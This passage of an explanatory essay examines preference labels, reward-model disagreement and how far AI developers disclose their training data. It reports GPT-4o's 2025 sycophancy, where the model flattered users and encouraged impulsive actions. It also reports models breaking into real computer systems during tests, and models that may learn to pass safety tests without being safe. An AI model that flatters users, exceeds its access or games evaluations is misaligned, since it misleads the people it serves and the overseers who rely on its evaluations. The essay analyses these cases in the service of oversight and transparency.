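new score = old score + C(prompt)

Here are two invented reward models that differ only in this way.

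| Answer | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Question about debt, answer A | 3 | 3 |
| Question about debt, answer B | 2 | 2 |
| Request for a poem, answer A | 1 | 51 |
| Request for a poem, answer B | 0 | 50 |

Two reward models could each predict that 73% of people will prefer answer A over answer B, both for a prompt requesting a poem and for one requesting advice about debt. The first model scores both debt answers above both poems, while the second does the reverse. More labels of the same kind could not settle which model is right, because annotators never compare a poem with advice about debt.

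This makes no difference to ordinary RLHF, in which the language model only chooses among answers to a given prompt. The constant multiplies the weight of every possible answer by the same factor, which cancels out because the probabilities must add up to 1. It does matter if a developer discards every prompt whose best answer scores below some threshold. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that it also matters when a developer combines several reward models by taking the lowest or middle score. They dealt with this by adding a small training penalty that pulled the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

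Adding a constant to the reward can also change which behaviour is best when the model earns a reward at each step of a task. Suppose a model can finish a task in 4 steps for a total reward of 8, or in 10 steps for a total of 5. Finishing early is better. If every step earned 1 point more, the totals would be 12 and 15, and taking longer would be better. Annotators who compared only recordings of equal length would give the same labels in both cases, because both recordings in each pair would gain the same number of points. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves this under the standard assumption that people prefer the recording with the higher total reward.

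The same paper proves that in some tasks, even labels with no errors can never be enough to identify the best behaviour. Perfectly consistent labels reveal the order of the answers but not how much better one is than another. Suppose everyone prefers a correct answer to an admission of ignorance, and an admission of ignorance to a wrong answer. Scores of 10, 9 and 0 would fit these labels, and so would 10, 1 and 0. A model with a 50% chance of being right would average 5 by guessing, so it should admit ignorance under the first set of scores and guess under the second.

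Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the scores will be used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a precise test. Unlimited data of a given kind would narrow the possible scoring rules to those that fit it, and the data are sufficient for a purpose if all of those rules give the same result for that purpose. By this test, complete labels can be enough to rank two answers to a prompt without being enough to decide when a model should guess.

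The same ambiguity affects features that never differed between the answers. If every answer about debt recommends a financial adviser, a reward model that adds up points for each feature could give that recommendation 5 points or −5 and fit the labels equally well. This is because, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain, labels identify only the points that affect the difference between two answers. The recommendation's score would matter only once the language model wrote an answer without it.

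### Different reward models from the same labels

An early experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues showed how much such reward models can differ. They pretrained five copies of Google's T5 model at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which set each copy's starting parameters and the sample of text it saw. They then trained each copy five times on the same preference labels, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models of each size.

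On held-out pairs from HH-RLHF's helpfulness data, the largest reward models were almost equally accurate, at 69.2% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The researchers then had reward models pick the best of 16 new answers to a prompt. Two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different answers more than half the time. In a separate test on summaries, reward models agreed less and less as reinforcement learning moved the language model away from its starting point, especially when the penalty for drifting was weak. Accuracy on held-out pairs alone would not have revealed these differences.

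Those models are now old and small, but later work has found similar disagreement. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) attached ten separate scoring layers to a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and trained only those layers on about 50,000 preference pairs, so that everything else was identical. The scores for the same answer had an average variance above 4 on each of four test sets, or a spread of roughly 2 points. The gap between the chosen and rejected answers also varied substantially between layers, so a constant offset in each layer's scores cannot explain all of the disagreement. However, layers that disagree about the size of the gap may still prefer the same answer.

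Changing the training seed can affect a reward model's scores mainly on difficult cases. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), reward models trained with five different seeds varied by only about 0.011 in their overall score on RewardBench 2, but by 0.072 on one part of the benchmark that requires telling apart answers of similar quality.

The choice of pretrained model can make a more systematic difference. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom". The researchers found the same tendency across ten leading reward models, with those built on Llama giving higher scores to words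 about individual achievement and those built on Gemma to words about relationships.

To test the cause of the gap, the researchers trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With 100,000 pairs or more, most of it disappeared, though a reward model based on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. The researchers looked mainly at one-word answers, so the differences in longer answers could be smaller. Even so, a reader who had all the labels but knew nothing about the pretrained models could not have predicted which reward model preferred "Freedom".

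Differences between reward models do not always carry over to the language models trained with them. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports an experiment that trained the same starting model with each of 17 reward models. The reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all produced language models that performed about equally well. This is good evidence that an ordinary reward model is often adequate for general performance, but weaker evidence about values or unusual requests.

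### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers can also change a model's behaviour without changing the annotators' labels. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

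OpenAI first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it wrote that it trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The relative weights of these signals affect the result. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to single answers in ChatGPT. It also changed the handling of memory and newer data.

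Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believed that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish the data outsiders would need to test it.

In a hypothetical example, two reward signals each score a frank answer and a flattering one, and the developer takes a weighted sum of the two scores for each answer.

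| Answer | Primary signal | User ratings | Total with weights 1 and 0 | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Flattering | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The primary signal prefers the frank answer throughout. Once user ratings have a weight of 0.4, training favours the flattering one.

OpenAI has not said what data its primary reward signal came from. If it came from ordinary annotators' labels, a random sample of them would have looked the same before and after the update, and might even have suggested that the model would become less sycophantic. A sample of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have been more useful, because users can favour agreeable answers. But a reader would also have needed to know how much weight each signal had in training to tell whether the ratings had enough influence to change the model's behaviour.

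Released labels could also have been out of date. OpenAI had made several updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, including the April update, and each involved new post-training. Labels from the original model would not have covered the later changes, even though the product kept the same name.

OpenAI had all of this information and still released the update. Its standard tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and they were not explicitly checking for sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet none of the tests it used to approve a release measured it. OpenAI trusted the positive results from users over the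 testers' doubts, which it later called the wrong decision.

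## Deciding what to release and who may see the rest

The developer has the evidence that outsiders lack and must decide how much of it to publish. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) describes openness as a spectrum. Some developers release only a model's weights (its trained parameters), while others also release the training data and code. NVIDIA's Nemotron models fall in between because the company has released much, but not all, of their data. A developer has a similar range of choices for its preference labels.

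### Five options and their costs

Suppose a developer has trained a model on a million preference pairs, most of them from its users' conversations. The developer could publish any of the following, each of which adds to the one above it.

| What the developer publishes | What an outsider could then find out | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| A written summary | How many labels there were, who made them, when, and how much weight they had | A few days' work |
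| The labelling guidelines | What the developer asked annotators to prefer | Rivals can copy them |
| A random sample of pairs | Which common preferences the labels express, and whether they fit the guidelines | Someone has to check every released pair for personal details |
| All the labels | Which rare kinds of pair exist, and what other models learn from the data | A much larger privacy check, and a finished dataset for rivals |
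| The reward model and checkpoints | Which training stage and which pairs caused a behaviour | Rivals see much of the training recipe, and anyone can run versions of the model with weaker safeguards |

Even a one-page summary can be useful. NVIDIA did not say how many new human labels it collected for Nemotron 3 Super, and that number would have narrowed down HelpSteer3's share considerably. A good summary would also give the proportions of human and AI labels, the models that wrote the answers, the number of pairs the developer discarded and the weight of each reward signal, though outsiders would have to trust the developer for everything in the summary.

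Annotation guidelines are easy to publish because they already exist. An outsider who has them can prompt the finished model and check whether its answer follows a given rule. If it doesn't, the outsider still can't tell whether the annotators ignored the rule or the model didn't learn it in training. The developer should also date the guidelines and say which task they covered, since OpenAI gave InstructGPT's contractors one set of priorities for training labels and another for the final evaluation.

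A sample is the first option that lets outsiders check the developer's account against the data. Most of the cost is in reading the pairs to check for personal details. At two minutes a pair and $30 an hour, a sample of 10,000 pairs would take about 330 hours and cost about $10,000, while a full set of a million would take about 33,000 hours and cost about $1 million. If the developer removes any pairs, it should publish how many and why, because the remaining pairs are no longer a random sample.

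Publishing all the labels would let researchers look for the clusters of a few hundred pairs that a sample can miss. But the developer couldn't withdraw the labels if a user later objected, because others might already have copied them and trained models on them, as people did with HH-RLHF.

Checkpoints let researchers trace a behaviour to its source, as Goodfire did with the Allen Institute's models. However, a checkpoint from before a model learned to refuse may help with dangerous requests that the finished model declines. This risk matters more for a highly capable model than for one with 7 billion parameters.

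Some developers publish even more. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, describes Snowball, a model from the open development project Marin, and reports that all the information needed to reproduce it is public. Feuer puts Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Marin had concentrated on pretraining until 2026 and depends on funding from a non-profit, so that gap is not a good measure of how far openness sets a developer back.

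A developer that can't publish its users' conversations could still release its reward model, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3 Ultra. A reward model outputs only a score, so it can't repeat a user's words. However, someone who already has a copy of a conversation might be able to test whether the model was trained on it.

### Users' privacy and Project Lily

Users' privacy is the best reason to withhold labels, because the most informative ones often come from real conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, describes how OpenAI collects labels of this kind. Cox had seen leaked instruction guides, Slack channels and real prompts, and the system that reviewers use to rate answers.

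OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' ChatGPT prompts and sometimes whole conversations. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several answers from ChatGPT. These ratings are easy to turn into preference pairs. One guide describes the desired style as "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The documents also show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to avoid describing itself as if it were human. This work is separate from OpenAI's reviews of chats in which a user seems to be planning to hurt someone.

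The dashboard leaves out usernames, but the prompts can still contain sensitive details. Some prompts come with a summary of the user's "memories", which covers what the person has used ChatGPT for and sometimes where they may live. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations.

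OpenAI responded that it runs conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information, before contractors see them. It had released the tool on April 22, 2026, and Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that it can detect names, addresses, account numbers and private dates, among other things. OpenAI acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. In its description of the filter, it warns that the tool can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous references to private matters, and can remove too much or too little when it has little context, especially in short texts. OpenAI instructs contractors to escalate any task in which they find personal information or a possible safety concern.

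Other companies have people read users' conversations too. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it uses human review to improve its models. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company limits the personal information its contractors see, but lets them see some for personalisation projects.

A filter may be good enough when the only readers are a few hundred contractors who are told to report what it misses, but not good enough for publication. Suppose 100,000 of the developer's million conversations contain a personal detail and the filter removes 98% of these details. About 2,000 conversations would still contain one. A random sample of 10,000 would include about 20 of these conversations, and a careful reader could find most of them. The hardest cases are details that identify someone only in combination, such as a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job.

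Removing personal details can also make the labels harder to interpret. A contractor who has read that a user is a nurse may prefer the more technical of two answers about a drug. If the developer then publishes the pair without that detail, the choice looks like a general preference for technical language.

A developer could instead ask users for permission to publish their conversations, or pay people to write prompts for publication. Users who agree may differ from those who refuse, so their pairs would not be a random sample of the full set. The developer could show how much this matters by publishing the same figures, such as how often the longer answer won, for both groups.

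Privacy is a reason to withhold the guidelines only if they include real conversations as examples. 404 Media's article quotes OpenAI's instructions to contractors but none of the users' prompts, and readers still learn something about what OpenAI wants from ChatGPT.

### Annotators, vendors and harmful content

Annotators also have a claim to privacy. Replacing each name with a random code still lets outsiders check whether one person gives consistent labels. But the code links everything that person has judged, so a colleague who recognised one written explanation could read the annotator's choices about abortion or immigration.

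Details about annotators' backgrounds increase the risk that someone could identify them. Suppose a dataset has 3,600 annotators and records their country (five options), age band (six), education level (four) and political position (five). There are 600 possible combinations, with an average of six people in each, and some would contain only one person. The developer could publish broader categories, or keep the profiles private and report how groups of at least 50 people voted. Keeping the profiles private protects annotators better, but outsiders could no longer look for differences that the developer had not thought to report.

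Vendors' contracts may also forbid publishing the labels. In an account from Hugging Face published by Interconnects, the writer criticizes vendors for restricting what customers may do with labels they have bought. The writer, who did not work at Meta, also makes the second-hand claim that the Llama 2 team wanted to disclose its training data but lawyers prevented it. The writer suggests that collecting labels in-house would probably reduce the problem, though it would take money and time.

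A contract is a real obstacle to releasing labels that a developer has already bought, but it is a weaker excuse for withholding labels the developer buys later, because it can negotiate permission to publish them before buying. A restriction on the labels may not cover the developer's own guidelines or the number of labels it bought.

Developers have good reason to withhold safety data that could help someone cause harm, such as working instructions for making a weapon, but this is probably a small part of the data. Crude jokes and insults are unpleasant to read but give nobody a new ability, and Anthropic published a great deal of such material in HH-RLHF. If a developer withholds all its safety data, outsiders lose the pairs that would best show when it wants a model to refuse.

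The developer could remove only the dangerous text and release the rest of each record. An entry might then list the subject as explosives and show that one answer was a refusal, the other complied with the request, and the labeler preferred the refusal. Outsiders could count how often labelers preferred refusals on each subject, but they couldn't check whether the developer had classified the answers correctly.

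### Competition and the missing commons

Competition is a more serious obstacle to release because labels are expensive and a published dataset is free to copy. The less data of this kind is public, the more a rival gains from a release. *There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026), an essay for the open-model organisation Open Athena, explains why so little post-training data is public.

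Pretraining needed a vast amount of text, which people had already put online for other reasons. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, holds about 10 petabytes and supplied around 60% of GPT-3's training data. Hall argues that post-training uses tasks instead of documents, and that people rarely record tasks in a form that a model can attempt again. For example, someone booking a trip changes their mind when a flight sells out, and that situation never recurs.

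To turn such an event into a task for reinforcement learning, a developer needs four things:

- a world in which the model can act and which can be reset after each attempt
- an intent, meaning what the person wanted
- tools for acting in that world
- a grader that checks whether the attempt succeeded

Software is the main exception, because programmers already save old versions of their code, describe what they want changed and write tests, but even there most of the record is unusable. SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, started with a little over 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 projects. Only 11,407 had a clear intent and a test, and about 80% of those could not be made to run properly. That left 2,294 tasks, roughly 2.5% of the original number.

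Many of the remaining tasks were also faulty. OpenAI later hired 93 programmers to review 1,699 of them, who flagged more than two-thirds for vague instructions, unfair tests or other major problems. OpenAI kept 500, and a later audit found that about a sixth of these were broken. Hall concludes that making post-training data is closer to manufacturing than to cleaning up existing text.

This argument applies only partly to preference labels. A preference pair consists of text, so it doesn't require a resettable environment, and a person's judgement replaces the grader. Votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit even provide a small public source of preferences, which Anthropic used before it trained on HH-RLHF. But those votes compare text that people wrote, so someone still has to collect judgements about current models' answers. The companies with the most users are in the best position to do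 that.

The shortage of public data gives a developer more reason to keep its labels private, but it also makes each release more useful to everyone else. Feuer reports that other new labs have responded by buying closed datasets from brokers. If rivals can buy similar data, secrecy protects a developer less than you might expect from the price of its labels.

Labels also lose value to rivals over time. A comparison between two answers from a 2025 model is less useful for training a 2027 model, which makes different mistakes. A developer could therefore publish its labels a year or two after the model's release. Until then, outsiders would learn nothing new about the current model, but afterward they could check whether the developer's earlier statements had been accurate.

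Competition, unlike privacy, can be a reason to withhold guidelines and aggregate figures. Rivals can learn from guidelines how a company wants its product to behave, though they could learn much of this by using the product. Exact mixing proportions are more sensitive because finding good ones takes experiments, as it did for Olmo 3. Rivals would learn much less from rounded figures, such as "about half of the labels came from people", but outsiders could still use them to answer many of their questions.

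### Legal exposure

Publishing conversations could expose a developer to lawsuits over copyright, privacy or what its model told someone, but keeping them private doesn't remove the legal risk. According to OpenAI, the New York Times demanded 20 million unpublished ChatGPT conversations in its lawsuit against the company, after first asking for 1.4 billion. The newspaper hoped to find examples of people using ChatGPT to get around its paywall. OpenAI objected that the demand would expose highly personal conversations from people with no connection to the case. A developer that wants to reduce this risk therefore has to store less as well as publish less.

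Legal exposure can also give a developer a reason to hide evidence of its own mistakes. If annotators had repeatedly preferred answers that encouraged self-harm, the developer's lawyers would have good reason to advise against publishing those pairs, even though the public could reasonably want to see them. Guidelines and aggregate figures could also be evidence in such a case. But a developer may be legally required to disclose some information.

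| Reason | Preference labels | Guidelines | Aggregate figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' privacy | Strong, unless users agreed to publication | None, if the examples are invented | Weak, if the groups are large |
| Annotators' privacy | Applies to identifiers, backgrounds and written reasons | None | Weak, if the groups are large |
| Vendor's contract | Often decisive for labels already bought | Weak, unless the vendor wrote them | Usually weak |
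| Harmful content | Strong for a small part | Applies to a few examples | None |
| Competition | Strong at first, then weaker | Moderate | Moderate for exact proportions |
| Legal exposure | Varies | Varies | Varies |

The first four reasons apply mainly to the labels. A developer that cites its users' privacy for withholding labels therefore needs a separate reason for withholding its guidelines, and another for withholding the size of its dataset.

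### Letting outside reviewers see the rest

A developer can also show private material to a few outsiders who then publish their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as training information, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are to publish evidence and reasoned conclusions instead.

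A METR review from October 2026 shows what private access can add, although it concerned the monitoring of AI models rather than preference labels. Anthropic had published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), in which it argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument using the company's internal version in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

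Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

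The public still has to take several things on trust. Readers of the review can't see the withheld examples, so they can't judge whether these were typical or whether another expert would have drawn the same conclusion. Jurkovic and colleagues also relied solely on the internal report, which Anthropic had written, so they could find differences between the two versions but not problems that Anthropic had left out of both.

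Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers report that their conclusions did not change after the company's feedback. That is good evidence that Anthropic did not use its veto to hide criticism in this case, but it does not show what would happen if the findings were much worse.

The reviewers had more access in the next review, but the public saw less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether they mattered to its findings. It published a table of the important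 evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

METR could still publish conclusions that complicated Anthropic's account. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it. A reviewer can fairly easily relay a secret count accurately, but readers who have only the reviewer's conclusion can't weigh ambiguous evidence for themselves.

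A statement about redactions is useful because these statements differ between reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. A reader can reasonably put more weight on the published evidence in that report than in the November assessment.

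Preparing material for reviewers can also uncover a company's mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. While assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic noticed that it had missed a set, which contained a fourth case. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. A developer that had to give reviewers every preference label behind a model might likewise discover data it had forgotten.

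### Objections to private review

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would generally treat auditing someone they had lived with or dated as a conflict of interest.

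Gyges wrote this before METR published its reviews that autumn. The reviews answer part of the criticism, since they show that METR was willing to publish unwelcome conclusions and that Anthropic let it. They don't answer the point about authority, because a reviewer who can only publish can't make a company change anything, and the company can end the arrangement.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects for a different reason, which would apply even if the reviewers were fully independent. An auditor needs an accepted standard to check against, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Good results on a company's tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them. Cotra argues that nobody can develop proper standards while experts judge the evidence in private and keep it hidden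 from others.

A reviewer who reports that a private preference dataset contains "no worrying amount" of flattery should also publish their definition of flattery, how they counted it and the result, so that others can dispute the conclusion without seeing the conversations. Nobody has established what amount is worrying, and Olmo 3 became more sycophantic after training on pairs that contained hardly any flattery.

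Reviewers may eventually examine the preference data that developers don't release. In a passage that Gyges quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that embedded evaluators should help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Anthropic claims in its risk report that its training processes are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced severe hidden misalignment. A reviewer with full access could look for evidence for or against that claim by drawing their own random sample of the preference labels, reading the pairs the developer discarded, and asking for a training run that leaves out any group of labels that looked suspicious.

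### Checking a claim without seeing the data

A developer could also prove some statements about its labels without showing anyone the labels. One approach uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps data hidden even from the machine's operator and can prove which program it has run. Lambert discussed the idea with Andrew Trask, the founder of OpenMined, which builds tools for analysing private data. Their interview covers an enclave trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute.

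For preference labels, the process could work like this:

1. The developer registers a hash of every pair, as in Karamuk and colleagues' sampling scheme.
2. The developer and the reviewer agree on a program and publish it. The program might count how often a refusal beat an answer that complied.
3. The enclave loads the private pairs, checks each against its hash and runs the program.
4. It outputs only the counts, with a digital signature showing which program produced them.

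The signature proves that the program ran on the registered pairs, but not that the program works well. If it detected refusals by searching for "I'm sorry", it could make the same mistakes as the auditors of HH-RLHF. But the program is public, so anyone could test it on a public dataset first.

Exact counts can also reveal private information. Suppose a reviewer asks how many pairs mention a particular illness, then asks again with one user's conversations left out. If the answer falls from 213 to 212, the reviewer has learned something about that user's health. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each count, which makes any published result almost equally likely whether or not one person's data was included.

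How much noise is necessary depends on a setting usually written ε. If each user contributed at most one pair, the average size of the noise under a standard method is:

average noise = 1 / ε

With ε at 0.1, the noise averages 10 pairs, and including any one user's data makes a given result at most about 11% more likely. An error of 10 hardly matters if users preferred the flattering response in 50,000 pairs, but it could completely hide a dangerous cluster of only 12. If each user could contribute up to 20 pairs, the average noise would rise to 200, which is close to the size of the clusters behind several of Olmo 3's narrow faults. The method is therefore much better for supporting claims about common preferences than for finding rare ones.

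An enclave also can't show that the developer registered everything it used. For that, the hashes would have to match a record of the training run, such as the one Liu and Sharma's method produces. In RLHF, the record would also have to cover the reward model's training, because that is where the labels are used. The fast version of Liu and Sharma's method relies on a program that the developer might tamper with. Running that program inside an enclave might prevent that, but outsiders would then have to trust the company that made the hardware.

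## Deciding whether a disclosure is adequate

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of their training data since August 2, 2025, and California's AB 2013 has required one since January 1, 2026. Both laws cover human preference labels, but each in only a few words.

### What the laws require for labels

AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems released since 2022 and available to Californians, except some used for security, aviation or defence. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets covering twelve items, which AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reproduces in full. Lawmakers tidied the wording a year later but kept the same twelve items, as AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* shows.

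The law's definition of training includes fine-tuning, so a developer can't leave out post-training. If a dataset has labels, the developer must describe "the types of labels used", but the law doesn't define "type", so a developer might write only "preference labels". The developer must also give the number of data points, but a broad range is enough, and the law doesn't clearly require a separate figure for each dataset.

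The disclosure rule is harder to apply to AI feedback. Developers must disclose whether they used synthetic data generation, which the law defines as using seed data to create artificial data with similar statistical characteristics. An answer written by a model probably fits that definition, but a model-generated label comparing two existing answers may not.

In the EU, providers of general-purpose AI models must fill in the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary must cover every stage of training, including alignment. Human labels belong under "Other sources of data", the last part of the list of sources. The examples there include "datasets labelled by humans commissioned by the provider" and "human generated data through reinforcement learning". The provider ticks a box and describes the data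 in its own words. AI feedback is reported separately, under synthetic data.

| What a reader might want to know | California | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people supplied labels | Types of labels | A description in the provider's own words |
| Which models supplied AI feedback | Only whether the developer used synthetic data | Names of models on the market, and information about others |
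| How many labels there were | Number of data points, in ranges | Total size of all text, in three ranges |
| Where the labels came from | Sources or owners, and whether the developer bought or licensed them | No fixed items |
| When people made them | Collection period and date of first use | Latest date for the training data as a whole |
| What the developer discarded | Whether it cleaned the data, and why | Only measures against illegal content |
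| Whether users' conversations contributed | Whether the data include personal information | Yes or no, with a description of the products |
| What the labelling guidelines were | No requirement | No requirement |

The EU's size ranges are almost useless for preference data. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Meta's 1,418,091 private comparisons for Llama 2 average 799 tokens each, or about 1.1 billion tokens in total. That is roughly 0.01% of a 10-trillion-token training set, so a developer could collect ten times as many human labels without moving its total training data into a different range.

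The rule for naming public datasets has the same weakness. Providers must list a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of that kind, such as text, that they used. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 300 billion tokens. Based on the averages Meta reported, HH-RLHF contains about 38 million tokens, roughly 1/8,000 of that threshold. A developer could train on all of HH-RLHF and cover it only in a general description of its other public datasets.

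If a company modifies someone else's model enough to become a provider, it reports only the data it used for the modification. Its summary could therefore be more informative about preference labels than the original developer's, which also covers trillions of tokens of web pages.

Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers since August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. When it supervises the summaries, the office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly and demand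 corrections, but it will not check whether the provider trained on particular content. It could ask a company to describe its human labels more fully, but it would not check the description against the labels.

### What the companies filed

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which is only a few short paragraphs long, lists among its sources "information that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". That could mean preference labels, example answers or test questions, but OpenAI doesn't identify any types of label. The only size it gives is "trillions of tokens" for all its data. It gives only approximate dates for when it began collecting data (2018) and when it first used its datasets (2021), so a reader can't date any of the labels.

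For the EU, OpenAI files a summary for each model it believes needs one. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the entry for other sources begins, "OpenAI and our vendors create data to help our models improve". Its one example is data that experienced professionals created to represent real office work. The entry does not mention preferences, comparisons or ratings.

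Anthropic was more direct in its California disclosure. Johnston reports in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that the company listed text, images, human preference data, and safety and adversarial data. It also named data labelling services among its continuing sources. This is stronger evidence that people's preferences helped to train Claude than job advertisements are. However, the disclosure covers Claude models as a group, so it doesn't show how much any recent model depended on preference data.

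Johnston is otherwise critical of the document, which a detection program classified as entirely AI-written. Anthropic gave the size of its datasets as "billions of tokens", although Meta had already trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024. Anthropic referred readers to its model documentation for collection dates, but Johnston found none in the documentation for Claude Opus 4.7. Johnston still thinks Anthropic's disclosure may be the best among its peers, and describes xAI's and OpenAI's as similarly vague.

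A reader can learn slightly more from a privacy notice than from these filings. Anthropic explains in its notice on model training that a model writes several responses to a prompt and human reviewers evaluate them for qualities such as helpfulness, safety and accuracy. The notice confirms the method but includes no numbers and no guidance on how reviewers should weigh one quality against another.

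Early filings may also set the standard for later ones. The law firm Goodwin (2026) observes that many developers seem to have waited for the largest companies to publish and will probably base their own statements on what those companies published.

### How researchers grade the EU summaries

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the EU summaries using a method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Each summary gets one grade for transparency and another for usefulness. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the lab reports that it had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. It had also identified 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which it could find none.

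| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 family | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

These grades show fairly well how seriously a company took the disclosure, but they are a poor guide to what it revealed about preference labels. The grading method reflects the purposes of the law, such as helping authors and website owners find out whether a developer used their work. A developer could therefore earn a good grade by naming the websites it copied, even if it described its human labels in one vague line.

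AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template explicitly asks for them. It also reports that Google had published a single document for a broad family of models despite significant differences in how it trained them, and that xAI's summary for Grok mentioned no measures for removing images of child sexual abuse. If providers leave out information the template explicitly requests, they are unlikely to volunteer details about annotators, which it does not request.

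Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which compares how much AI companies disclose, showed a similar pattern before either law was being enforced. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the index still found training data to be among the least transparent parts of AI development, especially how companies acquire the data and what the data is like.

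### xAI's challenge to the California law

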